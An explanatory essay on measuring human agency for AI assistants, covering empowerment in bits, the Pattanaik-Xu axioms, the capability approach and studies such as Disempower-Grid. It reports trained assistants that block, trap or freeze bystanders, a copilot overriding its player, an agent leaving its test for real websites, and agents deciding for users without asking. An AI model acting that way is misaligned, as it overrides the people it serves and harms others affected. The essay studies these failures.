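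## Measuring how much agency a person has

All the rules for combining people's welfare start from an estimate of what each person wants. An AI agent could act with less knowledge of what people want if it protected their agency and let them decide how to use it.

Suppose a person wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could move the objects out of the way. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) uses this example to distinguish solving a task for someone from helping her solve it. Clearing the hallway helps her wherever she is going, whereas carrying her requires the robot to know her destination and puts it in control of her movement.

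People's goals are hard for an AI agent to learn. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's preferences change, that behaviour doesn't fully reveal them, and that predictions of them will always be uncertain. It may therefore be safer to give people more options than to rely on guesses about their goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, base this idea on the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues. If most goals favour having more options, then giving someone more options will probably help her, whatever her goal is. They accept that more options may not help with any particular goal.

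Losing control also seems to hurt people directly. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people avoid situations where their actions seem to make no difference, and that their mental health can suffer if they can't escape. The paper also cites experiments in which people with little influence over a control task felt frustrated and performed worse.

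According to these arguments, agency is valuable because of its effects. Someone who believes she has a right to make a choice herself doesn't need these arguments, but she still needs a way to tell whether an AI agent has reduced her agency.

### Empowerment in bits

The usual measure in this research is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel. A person puts in actions, later states come out, and her empowerment is the most information she could send through the channel. The calculation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

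$$I(A;S') = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

Here *p*(*a*) is how often she takes action *a*, *p*(*s*′ | *a*) is the probability that state *s*′ follows, and *p*(*s*′) is how often *s*′ comes about overall. Empowerment in state *s* is the highest value that any way of choosing actions could give:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

*A* can also stand for a sequence of actions, and *S*′ for a state many steps later. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the simplest cases: empowerment is zero if actions have no effect, and log₂ *N* bits if someone can bring about any of *N* distinguishable states at will.

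The distribution over actions, *p*(*a*), that reaches the maximum is used only for calculation. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't choose its actions that way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second quantity, effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and takes *p*(*a*) from the person's actual behaviour. This is much easier to estimate, because a record of what someone did is usually all that a designer has.

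The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a housemate can make toast, porridge, eggs or pancakes, and reliably gets the breakfast they choose.

| Situation | Empowerment (maximum) | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| All four available, each chosen equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two blocked, the other two chosen equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All four available, but she always has porridge | 2 bits | 0 |
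| Only porridge available | 0 | 0 |
| No porridge, the other three chosen equally often | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| A faulty machine serves one of the four at random, whatever she does | 0 | 0 |

The faulty machine shows how empowerment differs from a count of reachable states. She could still get any of the four breakfasts, but she has no influence over which one.

The effective version is a poor measure of freedom for someone who knows what she wants. The porridge lover scores 0 whether or not she has other options, so an agent could throw out all the other food without lowering her score. Hiding the porridge could even raise her score to 1.58 bits if she then varied her breakfast, while the maximum would correctly fall from 2 bits to 1.58.

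Under the formula for effective empowerment, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing. Yang and colleagues explain the measure with two agents locked in separate rooms, and write that the one with a key has more effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. Their example fits maximum empowerment instead. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", since the first requires randomness and the second tends to remove it. The result also depends on whose behaviour the designer pools. If four housemates each eat the same breakfast every day, and no two eat the same one, each scores 0 individually, but their pooled record gives 2 bits.

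The maximum is closer to what people usually mean by freedom because it includes things a person could do but doesn't. But it also includes things she doesn't know she could do, such as cooking the eggs hidden behind the flour. Neither version accounts for a robot's unused power to empty the cupboard whenever it likes, which matters to people who understand freedom as non-domination.

### Moving blocks and opening doors

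Du and colleagues were the first to test the idea with real users. Their agent receives

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}},$$

where the first term covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment.

The first experiment simulated a person in a gridworld, trapped by blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. When blocks surrounded her on all four sides, an assistant that inferred her goal from her movements always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was right, taking 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded only 50 percent of the time when it considered every square a possible goal, and 55 percent when it had two candidates and neither was right. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of her goal. She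 then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. An assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time, though it took 4.8 steps on average.

For the user study, Du and colleagues chose Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but didn't have the location of the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations of the flight and received a bonus that increased with the variance of their final positions. The 20 participants landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with the one that received the bonus.

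The empowerment bonus made the copilot keep the craft slow and steady. Players said this made parts of the task easier, but some also noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. They rated their control of the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. So the study is better evidence that the method helps people succeed than that it makes them feel in control. If the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which left the craft able to go anywhere but kept the player from landing.

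Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator for trying out another agent's actions. They measured the other agent's choice in three ways: the number of states it could reach within *n* steps, the entropy of its state after *n* steps, and the entropy of its next action. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, also measured in bits. If the environment has no randomness, the second measure equals effective empowerment. Otherwise, randomness can raise the second measure even when the agent has no more choice. The third takes the least computation, but an agent that hesitates scores higher than one that is certain of its next move, which scores zero even if it has many options.

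In one gridworld, a leader had to get through a door to reach an apple, and only the helper could hold the door open by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this without being told about the apple. In another gridworld, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Because a dead end offers few next moves, some helpers that looked only a short way ahead protected the leader's options by blocking the entrance, which kept the leader from the apple. Looking further ahead fixed this problem.

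The measure that takes little computation worked well in two larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on either side of an apple to collect it, and a helper that maximised the leader's choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers shielded a leader from pursuers, who caught the leader less often when the helpers maximised its choice than when they shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the measure gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when it was caught.

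Myers and colleagues scaled the approach up by training the assistant to predict the future twice, once with knowledge of the person's current action and once without. If the first prediction is better, her action made a difference. The assistant's reward is an estimate of

$$\log \frac{P(s^{+}\mid s, a^{R}, a^{H})}{P(s^{+}\mid s, a^{R})},$$

where $a^{H}$ is the person's action, $a^{R}$ is the assistant's, and $s^{+}$ is a later state. Averaged over what happens, this ratio is the effective empowerment. They tested the method in Overcooked, a game about cooking together in an awkward kitchen, with a partner trained to imitate human play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

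| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant that tried to work out its partner's reward did much worse than one that moved at random. But the partner was a program, and Myers and colleagues did not test the method with people.

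They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a person a certain average reward, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person acts roughly rationally, that every state is reachable, and that her rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, so that she is as likely to care about one state as another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a reason to doubt the last assumption. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

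Each of these assistants served one person, so the experiments can't show what happens when an assistant moves a block out of that person's way and into someone else's way.

### Writing assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often produce a large block of code with one wrong assumption that the user has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop where the user had a decision to make.

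The method needs only finished programs as training data. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the author's next words were. It then picks the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop. Typing predictable text gives a person little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant writes it and leaves the less predictable parts to her.

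In simulation, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The trained assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192 percent compared with assistants trained in a standard way on the same programs. Eighteen people then tried one of the trained assistants and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, which may explain some of the preference, but in the simulation short suggestions alone did not work as well as the training.

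The method uses an action's unpredictability as an upper limit on its effective empowerment, without calculating empowerment itself. A predictable action must therefore have little effective empowerment. This has the same problem as the porridge lover example, because a decision can be easy to predict and still matter a great deal. Ellis and colleagues expect that assistants beyond coding could infer when a person would predictably take an action and take it for her. An agent selling Matt Robb's keyboard might correctly predict that he would agree to a pickup. Robb wanted to be asked, but by this measure he would lose almost nothing if the agent agreed for him.

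An assistant can also affect what people are able to do later. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for chat assistants, includes simulated students who ask for guidance but not the answer. An assistant scores well if it helps them work through the problem without giving the answer away. The benchmark relates this to empowerment because learning adds to a person's ability to shape the future. A coding assistant that accounts only for the next few lines of code wouldn't detect a decline in its user's ability to program.

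In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the empowerment of AI agents themselves to find out whether agents with more influence over their surroundings are also more capable. Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from text logs of what an agent saw and did, without using information about its goal. In small puzzles where they could calculate the true value, the estimates tracked it closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they removed the prompt's instruction to reason before acting, an agent's empowerment in a gridworld fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its rewards fell too.

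The results were less consistent on realistic tasks. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, empowerment rose with reward in three of four areas, but not in online shopping, where success depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. The model Qwen had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks because it left the test for real websites in 40 percent of its runs. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smallest ones had the highest empowerment because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. In each case, the agent's actions affected what it saw next but didn't help with the task.

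The measure may still be useful for monitoring. In a version of WebArena where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page, typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score comes from the estimation method. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o, but the same measure could help detect when any agent gains access to something.

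### Three axioms that lead to counting

Song and colleagues acknowledge that having more options isn't always better, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Economists had already debated this problem. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for ranking menus of options by the freedom they offer. First, any two menus with one option each offer equal freedom. Second, a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

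Together, these harmless-sounding axioms imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. For the housemate's breakfasts, the first axiom implies that toast alone ties with eggs alone. The third lets us add porridge to both, so the menu of toast and porridge ties with the menu of eggs and porridge. Similarly, porridge alone ties with pancakes alone, and adding eggs to both makes eggs and porridge tie with eggs and pancakes. Toast and porridge therefore tie with eggs and pancakes, and the same steps work for any two menus of equal size. The second axiom implies that toast and eggs offer more freedom than toast alone. Adding porridge to both then makes three options offer more freedom than two, and so on for larger menus.

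When every action has a certain and distinct result, the maximum empowerment of a menu with *N* options is log₂ *N*. This rises with *N*, so it ranks menus the same way as counting their options, and the objections to counting apply to it too. Effective empowerment breaks the second axiom, because adding toast to the porridge lover's menu doesn't change her score.

Amartya Sen objected that the counting rule ignores how good the options are, so three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. A comfortable cell does not make a prisoner freer, which supports the first axiom, but this argument is much less convincing as a defence of the whole ranking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed an extreme case. A person has three steps to reach one of four goals. A robot can make the goals reachable, or it can block them and give her a board with seven switches that do nothing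 useful. On the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, only 13 histories are possible, or 3.7 bits, because she either reaches one of the four goals at one of the three steps or reaches none. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches.

In another of their examples, someone has rewired a device with two settings so that each setting produces the other's result. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about what the user was trying to do, but she never gets what she wants, whereas before the rewiring she got it 90 percent of the time.

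Options also differ in how similar they are to one another, which Pattanaik and Xu recognised as a problem for their third axiom. Their first axiom says that a traveller who can only take the train is as free as one who can only take a blue car. By the third axiom, they should remain equally free if each can also take a red car, but a train and a car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour. Measuring empowerment in bits has the same weakness, because the designer decides which states count as different. If toast with jam and toast with honey are separate states, a robot can increase the housemate's empowerment by buying honey.

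Pattanaik and Xu later proposed two ways to try to fix the count of options. One was to group similar options and count the groups. The other, in a separate paper, was to count only the options that some reasonable person might choose. The first requires a standard of similarity and the second a standard of reasonableness, but the axioms don't specify either standard.

An older approach values options by what a person might want, instead of counting them. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed that a preference for keeping options open can reflect uncertainty about one's own future tastes. A menu is then worth the expected value of whichever option the person turns out to like best. Suppose the housemate is equally likely to wake up wanting toast or eggs, and each is worth 10 when she wants it and 4 when she doesn't. A kitchen with both is worth 10, and one with only toast is worth 7. Adding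 porridge that is always worth 3 changes nothing. Turner and colleagues' measure of power has the same form, with random reward functions in place of uncertain tastes. Under this approach, useless switches add nothing if nobody would ever want them, but the designer has to go back to guessing what people might want, and how much.

Even options that people value can be worth giving up. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple with a child has far fewer places to go on holiday, but that an assistant should not keep people from having children for that reason. People also often choose commitments such as a marriage or a lease because they close off options.

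### What people are able to do and be

Sen's own answer was the capability approach, which he developed from 1979 onwards. It starts with functionings, the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed, being healthy or taking part in community life. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings that she could achieve. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but the person fasting could eat. An agent that only records behaviour observes the same thing in both cases, so effective empowerment doesn't distinguish them.

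Sen's approach also explains why having a thing isn't enough, as when the salt is on a top shelf that the shorter cook can't reach. Sen would ask whether she can cook and eat a meal, which depends on her as well as on the kitchen.

Unlike a count of options, the capability approach gives weight to what people have reason to value, so someone has to decide which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list because he thought the right one depends on its purpose and should come out of public discussion. Both positions are hard for an agent's designer to apply. Nussbaum's items are too broad to determine what a robot should do with the milk, and a household can't hold a public discussion every time an agent meets a stranger.

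In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) look for a simpler measure, partly because such a list of capabilities is hard to compile. They draw on Sen and object that empowerment has no clear connection to the goals people can attain, but they measure power over a wide range of possible goals instead of a chosen set of capabilities. The designer then doesn't have to rank capabilities, but loses some of the ranking's ability to give important choices more weight. Measured in bits, Robb's choice of whether a stranger may come to his door counts for no more than his choice of whether his agent ends a message with "Thanks" or "Cheers".

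## How an assistant serving one user can disempower a bystander

Du and colleagues built an assistant that freed a trapped person by moving heavy blocks in a gridworld, where there was nobody else for the blocks to obstruct. Yang and colleagues added a bystander who moves around in the same space as the user the assistant serves. Of the three, only the assistant learns. The user and the bystander have separate goals and rewards, so neither gains directly from the other's failure.

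The idea came from care work. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) pointed out in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* that a carer often wants to support someone's autonomy in general, without knowing what that person wants to do next, and that family members and other carers usually share the home. The full paper, revised in 2026, adds the examples of a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way and a coding assistant whose infrastructure changes break other developers' work.

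### The bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about the state *H* steps later. The assistant also influences which situations people get into, so they add up empowerment over a whole episode:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[E_i(S_0) + \gamma\,E_i(S_1) + \gamma^{2}\,E_i(S_2) + \dots\right].$$

Here π is the assistant's policy, $S_0, S_1, \ldots$ are the successive states, $E_i$ is effective empowerment, and *i* is either the user *U* or the bystander *B*. The assistant learns to maximise $J_U$. Its reward does not include $J_B$, which the researchers only record. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between two assistants:

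$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi).$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. The reference assistant, with policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, works in the same place with the same two people, and in the experiments it acts at random. A bystander who starts in a cramped corner has little empowerment under either assistant, so subtracting one value from the other avoids attributing the corner's effect to the assistant.

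### A theorem about losses and gains

The paper's theorem gives a condition under which $D_B$ must be positive. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, both relative to what the reference assistant would achieve on average. The quantity η measures how much more often the learned assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the situations it gets into. Finally, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ is a ceiling on what the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. The theorem states that

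$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; D_B > 0.$$

Suppose an office has three meeting rooms. A manager has booked one, a colleague needs one of the other two, and both pick at random among the rooms open to them. The manager's assistant acts once. It can reserve a second room as a spare or do one of three other things that don't affect the rooms. With the spare, the manager can choose between two rooms (one bit) and the colleague has only one room left (zero bits). Without the spare, these numbers are reversed.

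A reference assistant that acts at random reserves the spare a quarter of the time, so the colleague has 0.75 bits on average. An assistant trained for the manager might reserve it 90 percent of the time, which makes the excess η equal to 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Each reservation leaves the colleague 0.75 bits below the reference average, so the excess reservations produce a loss of 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.49 bits. In the other 10 percent of cases, the colleague is 0.25 bits above that average, which contributes a gain of 0.025 bits. The loss is larger, so the theorem applies. The colleague ends up with 0.1 bits on average instead of 0.75.

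The proof depends mostly on the ceiling on gains. If the bystander's losses exceed anything they could gain elsewhere, a net loss follows almost by arithmetic. The user's gain, $\delta_U$, doesn't appear in the inequality and only explains why training an assistant for the user would favor such actions. The theorem doesn't show whether the assistant will choose them, or how often. To predict disempowerment from a floor plan, we would first have to work out what the assistant will learn to do.

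### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to find out how often an assistant disempowers a bystander. It is a set of gridworlds with walls and boxes that people can't walk through. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their goal, and a new goal then appears on another free square. An episode lasts 50 steps. The main experiments used five-by-five grids and four kinds of assistant.

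| Assistant | Boxes it can move | Can stand in people's way | Can freeze the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | Those next to it, by pushing | Yes | No |
| Pushes and pulls | Those next to it, in either direction | Yes | No |
| Moves any box | Any box, from anywhere | No | No |
| Moves any box and freezes | Any box, from anywhere | No | Yes |

Each kind of assistant had one of two objectives. The first was to maximise the user's empowerment, without knowing anyone's goal. The second was to make the user likely to reach its goal, as an assistant that infers goals would try to do. The researchers gave assistants with this second objective the user's goal, so they could not guess it wrong.

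Yang and colleagues ran each combination on 100 computer-generated layouts. Depending on the combination, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of layouts. On the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so the layout can't be the only cause. More capable assistants didn't always disempower the bystander more often. The researchers see some hope in this, because a more capable assistant with the right objective might help its user and do less damage to others.

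The gap between 27 and 96 percent is too wide to result from which 100 layouts the program happened to generate. The rates are harder to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. The researchers estimate empowerment from random simulations, so an assistant that made no real difference could still seem to disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts. The 96 percent rate is far above that level, and the 27 percent rate is below it. At 27 percent, the bystander did at least as well in 73 of the 100 layouts as with an assistant acting at random.

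The layouts also make disempowerment easier to find. The program that generates them puts the user in a spot with few ways out, surrounded by boxes, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore starts with a lot to gain, while the bystander has something to lose. This is a sensible way to study how the effect arises, but we can't infer from it how common the effect would be in an ordinary office or kitchen.

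The measurement also differs from the definition. To estimate the bystander's empowerment at a given moment, the program tries each of the bystander's possible moves. It then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps, and records which square the bystander ends up on. Trying every move helps because the simulated bystander always follows a planned route to its goal, so its real moves are predictable and carry almost no information.

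The estimate measures how freely the bystander can move over three steps, starting from wherever the assistant's earlier behaviour has left it. If a box closes a corridor four squares away, the estimate doesn't change until the bystander comes closer. And because the simulated assistant moves at random, the estimate misses an assistant that would block whatever the bystander does. Such an assistant would look harmless until it had actually reduced the bystander's room to move. The paper presents sensitivity to the assistant's policy as an advantage of empowerment over reachability, but the estimate captures only part of that sensitivity.

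### Blocked goals, bottlenecks and frozen bystanders

The assistants disempowered bystanders in four ways. The simplest was to stand on the bystander's goal. An assistant with a body takes up a square, and its objective gives it no reason to avoid the bystander's goal if the user is equally free wherever it stops.

Assistants also created bottlenecks. An earlier version of the paper by Yang and colleagues describes a layout with a narrow hallway, where an assistant pushed a box to one side and shut the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box, but it had no reason to prefer that option. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did.

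In other layouts, the assistant did not free a trapped bystander. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. An assistant that ignores a trapped bystander takes nothing away compared with one that does nothing, but it does compared with one that moves boxes at random, because random moves would sometimes free the bystander. Under the random baseline, some failures to help therefore count as disempowerment, much as Batman's keeping his golf clubs counted as harm under the simplest account of harm.

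The fourth way was to freeze the bystander, which only the most capable assistant could do. In the earlier version of the paper, a freeze lasted four steps, and an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to use it more during training. As it did so, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. One likely reason is that a frozen bystander can't wander into the user's path, so the user's moves have more reliable results.

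In the revised experiments, the assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander far more than the one that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that this comes from a difference between the two objectives. An assistant pursuing a single destination only needs to keep the user's route clear, so a bystander frozen anywhere off that route is no longer a risk. If the assistant is instead trying to let the user go anywhere, a frozen bystander is one more obstacle, so freezing has a drawback as well as a benefit. If this hypothesis is right, knowing exactly what the user wants can make an assistant more willing to harm everyone else, and better goal inference would not solve the problem.

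Comparing a trained assistant with a random baseline may understate how much it freezes the bystander. Suppose an assistant has 14 possible actions and one of them freezes the bystander for four steps. An assistant that acts at random would keep the bystander frozen for roughly a quarter of the episode. A trained assistant that froze it for a fifth of the episode could count as an improvement, although few people would accept being immobilised for that much of their day.

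### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\left[J_U(\pi) + J_B(\pi)\right].$$

Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues had proposed such a sum in 2020 for agents that work together. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related idea, in which a robot moving through a group of people earns a reward for preserving their empowerment. According to the paper, a robot that seeks its own empowerment tries to push others away. The robot rewarded for preserving people's empowerment had no user to favour, so it never had to choose between a user and a bystander.

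Yang and colleagues tested joint empowerment on 110 layouts in which a person must pick up a key before reaching the goal earns a reward. The layouts were variations on one floor plan, with the same walls, boxes and starting positions but different positions for the keys and goals. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box that would have blocked the way.

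The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the other 48 percent. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it also brought the bystander significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

The bystander's gains from joint empowerment were small. In the earlier version of the paper, the bystander's empowerment was 2.08 percent higher than with a random assistant in the layouts where it rose, and 0.59 percent lower in the rest. (That version's appendix counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would make the share with a rise 48 percent, not 52.) A statistically significant gain in the layouts with a rise was to be expected, since the researchers had grouped them for showing one. Comparing the two trained assistants across all the layouts is a fairer test, and the bystander clearly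 did better with the joint one. So joint empowerment mostly prevented the damage, and left the bystander about as free as a random assistant would have.

This reduced the help the user received, but the user was still better off than with no competent help. In the one layout the paper shows in detail, both people had more empowerment and more reward with the joint assistant than with a random one. The 2025 abstract described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another, and the later results show that this protection can make the assistant less useful to its user.

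Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on how much the bystander should count. The sum gives both people a weight of 1, which Yang and colleagues don't justify. They mention the more general form $J_U + \lambda J_B$, in which λ works like a caring coefficient, but report results only for equal weights. In the meeting-room example, reserving the spare gives the manager one bit and takes one bit from the colleague. The assistant is therefore indifferent when λ is 1, but always leaves the room free when λ is 1.1 and always takes it when λ is 0.9. The experiment can't show which weight is right, and Yang and colleagues leave open whose interests an assistant ought to serve. Heitzig and Potham, however, argue for a weighting that counts the least powerful people most.

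Equal weights also become harder to defend as the number of bystanders grows. If nine bystanders share the space, the user accounts for only a tenth of the objective, and it is unclear why anyone would pay for the assistant. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which the earlier version of the paper calls a potentially unrealistic assumption. That version suggests combining empowerment with general human goals or with social norms. A norm such as "don't leave boxes in the hallway" would have prevented the bottleneck without making the user worse off and without the assistant having to estimate the bystander's empowerment.

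### Bystanders who adapt, larger groups and language models

The simulated bystander never learns from what the assistant does. A real colleague who kept finding the hallway blocked would take another route, move the box or complain to the user. People might also stop trying to use the hallway, and then the loss would be greater than in the experiment. Still, bystanders lost empowerment under two different models of fixed behaviour. In the earlier version, the user and the bystander had learned their policies alongside a random assistant, while in the revision they follow a standard path-planning algorithm.

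No replication with several bystanders or with language-model agents appears to have been published by December 2026. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of larger groups. It extended empowerment to many agents moving continuously instead of from square to square. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums, each controlled by an agent that could apply a limited turning force. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung its pendulum upright and held it there, which constrained the weaker one. When they were about equally strong, both could get their pendulums upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would.

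In another experiment, 99 members of a simulated flock maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and flew against the direction of the flock, while the others lined up with one another. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group sacrificing its own freedom of direction. The followers were the leader's helpers, so the experiment shows how helping can restrict the helper. It doesn't include anyone like the bystander in the hallway, who neither helps nor receives help.

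Other researchers have cited the gridworld result without testing it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mentions it briefly, then models one person and one adviser. Its definition of power could still improve how we measure a bystander's disempowerment. Drawing on the idea of freedom as non-domination, it defines a person's power as what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. Under the same definition, a bystander would lose power as soon as an assistant was able to freeze her, even if it never did.

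Research on language-model assistants has paid more attention to their users than to bystanders. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. Of the 123 roles it identified, 100 belonged to people who used the assistant or communicated through it, and 23 belonged to people involved indirectly, such as someone named in a user's emails or overheard by a microphone.

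Ellis and colleagues have applied the empowerment objective to language models, but their study of coding assistants didn't examine whether coworkers who share the same code could still do their own work. The experiment with agents that did one another favours came closer because it measured harm to an absent team, but only by counting broken tests, not the options the team lost.

A direct test now looks feasible. Training one assistant on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so other groups could easily repeat the gridworld experiments with an idle assistant as the baseline, several bystanders or a minimum size of loss. For language models, researchers could apply Song and colleagues' estimator, which works from text logs, to a bystander's logs in a shared code repository, with and without the user's assistant at work. They would have to check what the scores reflect,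 because the estimator also gave high scores to agents that produced many different error messages. A bystander could seem to have gained empowerment if the assistant made each of their commands fail in a new way.

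## An objective built from everyone's power to reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the chance that she would reach each of the goals she might have, rather than by information, because a command that fails in a new way carries information but brings nobody closer to what they want. They built an objective for AI agents on this idea in 2025 and derived a revised version from axioms in August 2026. The objective combines the power of every person in the agent's model of the world, so a bystander counts as much as the agent's principal.

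The agent needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how a person would behave if she had each goal. It doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. The objective turns these inputs into a score for one person, then for everyone at one moment, and finally for the whole future.

### One person's power in bits

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wants. Person *h*'s capability for goal *g* in state *s* is

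$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and not in } g\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The average assumes that she pursues *g* while the agent and everyone else behave as the model predicts. Capability is therefore the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for every step it takes. Her power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

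$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The reliability parameter ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The table applies the formula with ζ = 2 to the housemate's four breakfasts, leaving out delays and any other goals.

| Situation | Power in bits | Maximum empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| She gets whichever breakfast she chooses | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but she always has porridge | 2 | 2 |
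| Only porridge is available | 0 | 0 |
| A faulty machine serves one of the four at random | −2 | 0 |
| Each button brings the wrong breakfast, and she never works out the pattern | −∞ | 2 |

Power is the same in the first two rows because it depends on what would happen if she wanted eggs, even if she never does. The formula also allows for her mistakes. If the model predicts that she would overlook the eggs behind the flour, they add nothing to her power until someone shows her where they are. In the full 2026 version, every state must belong to some goal, so a person always has at least one goal already fulfilled and her power can't fall below 0.

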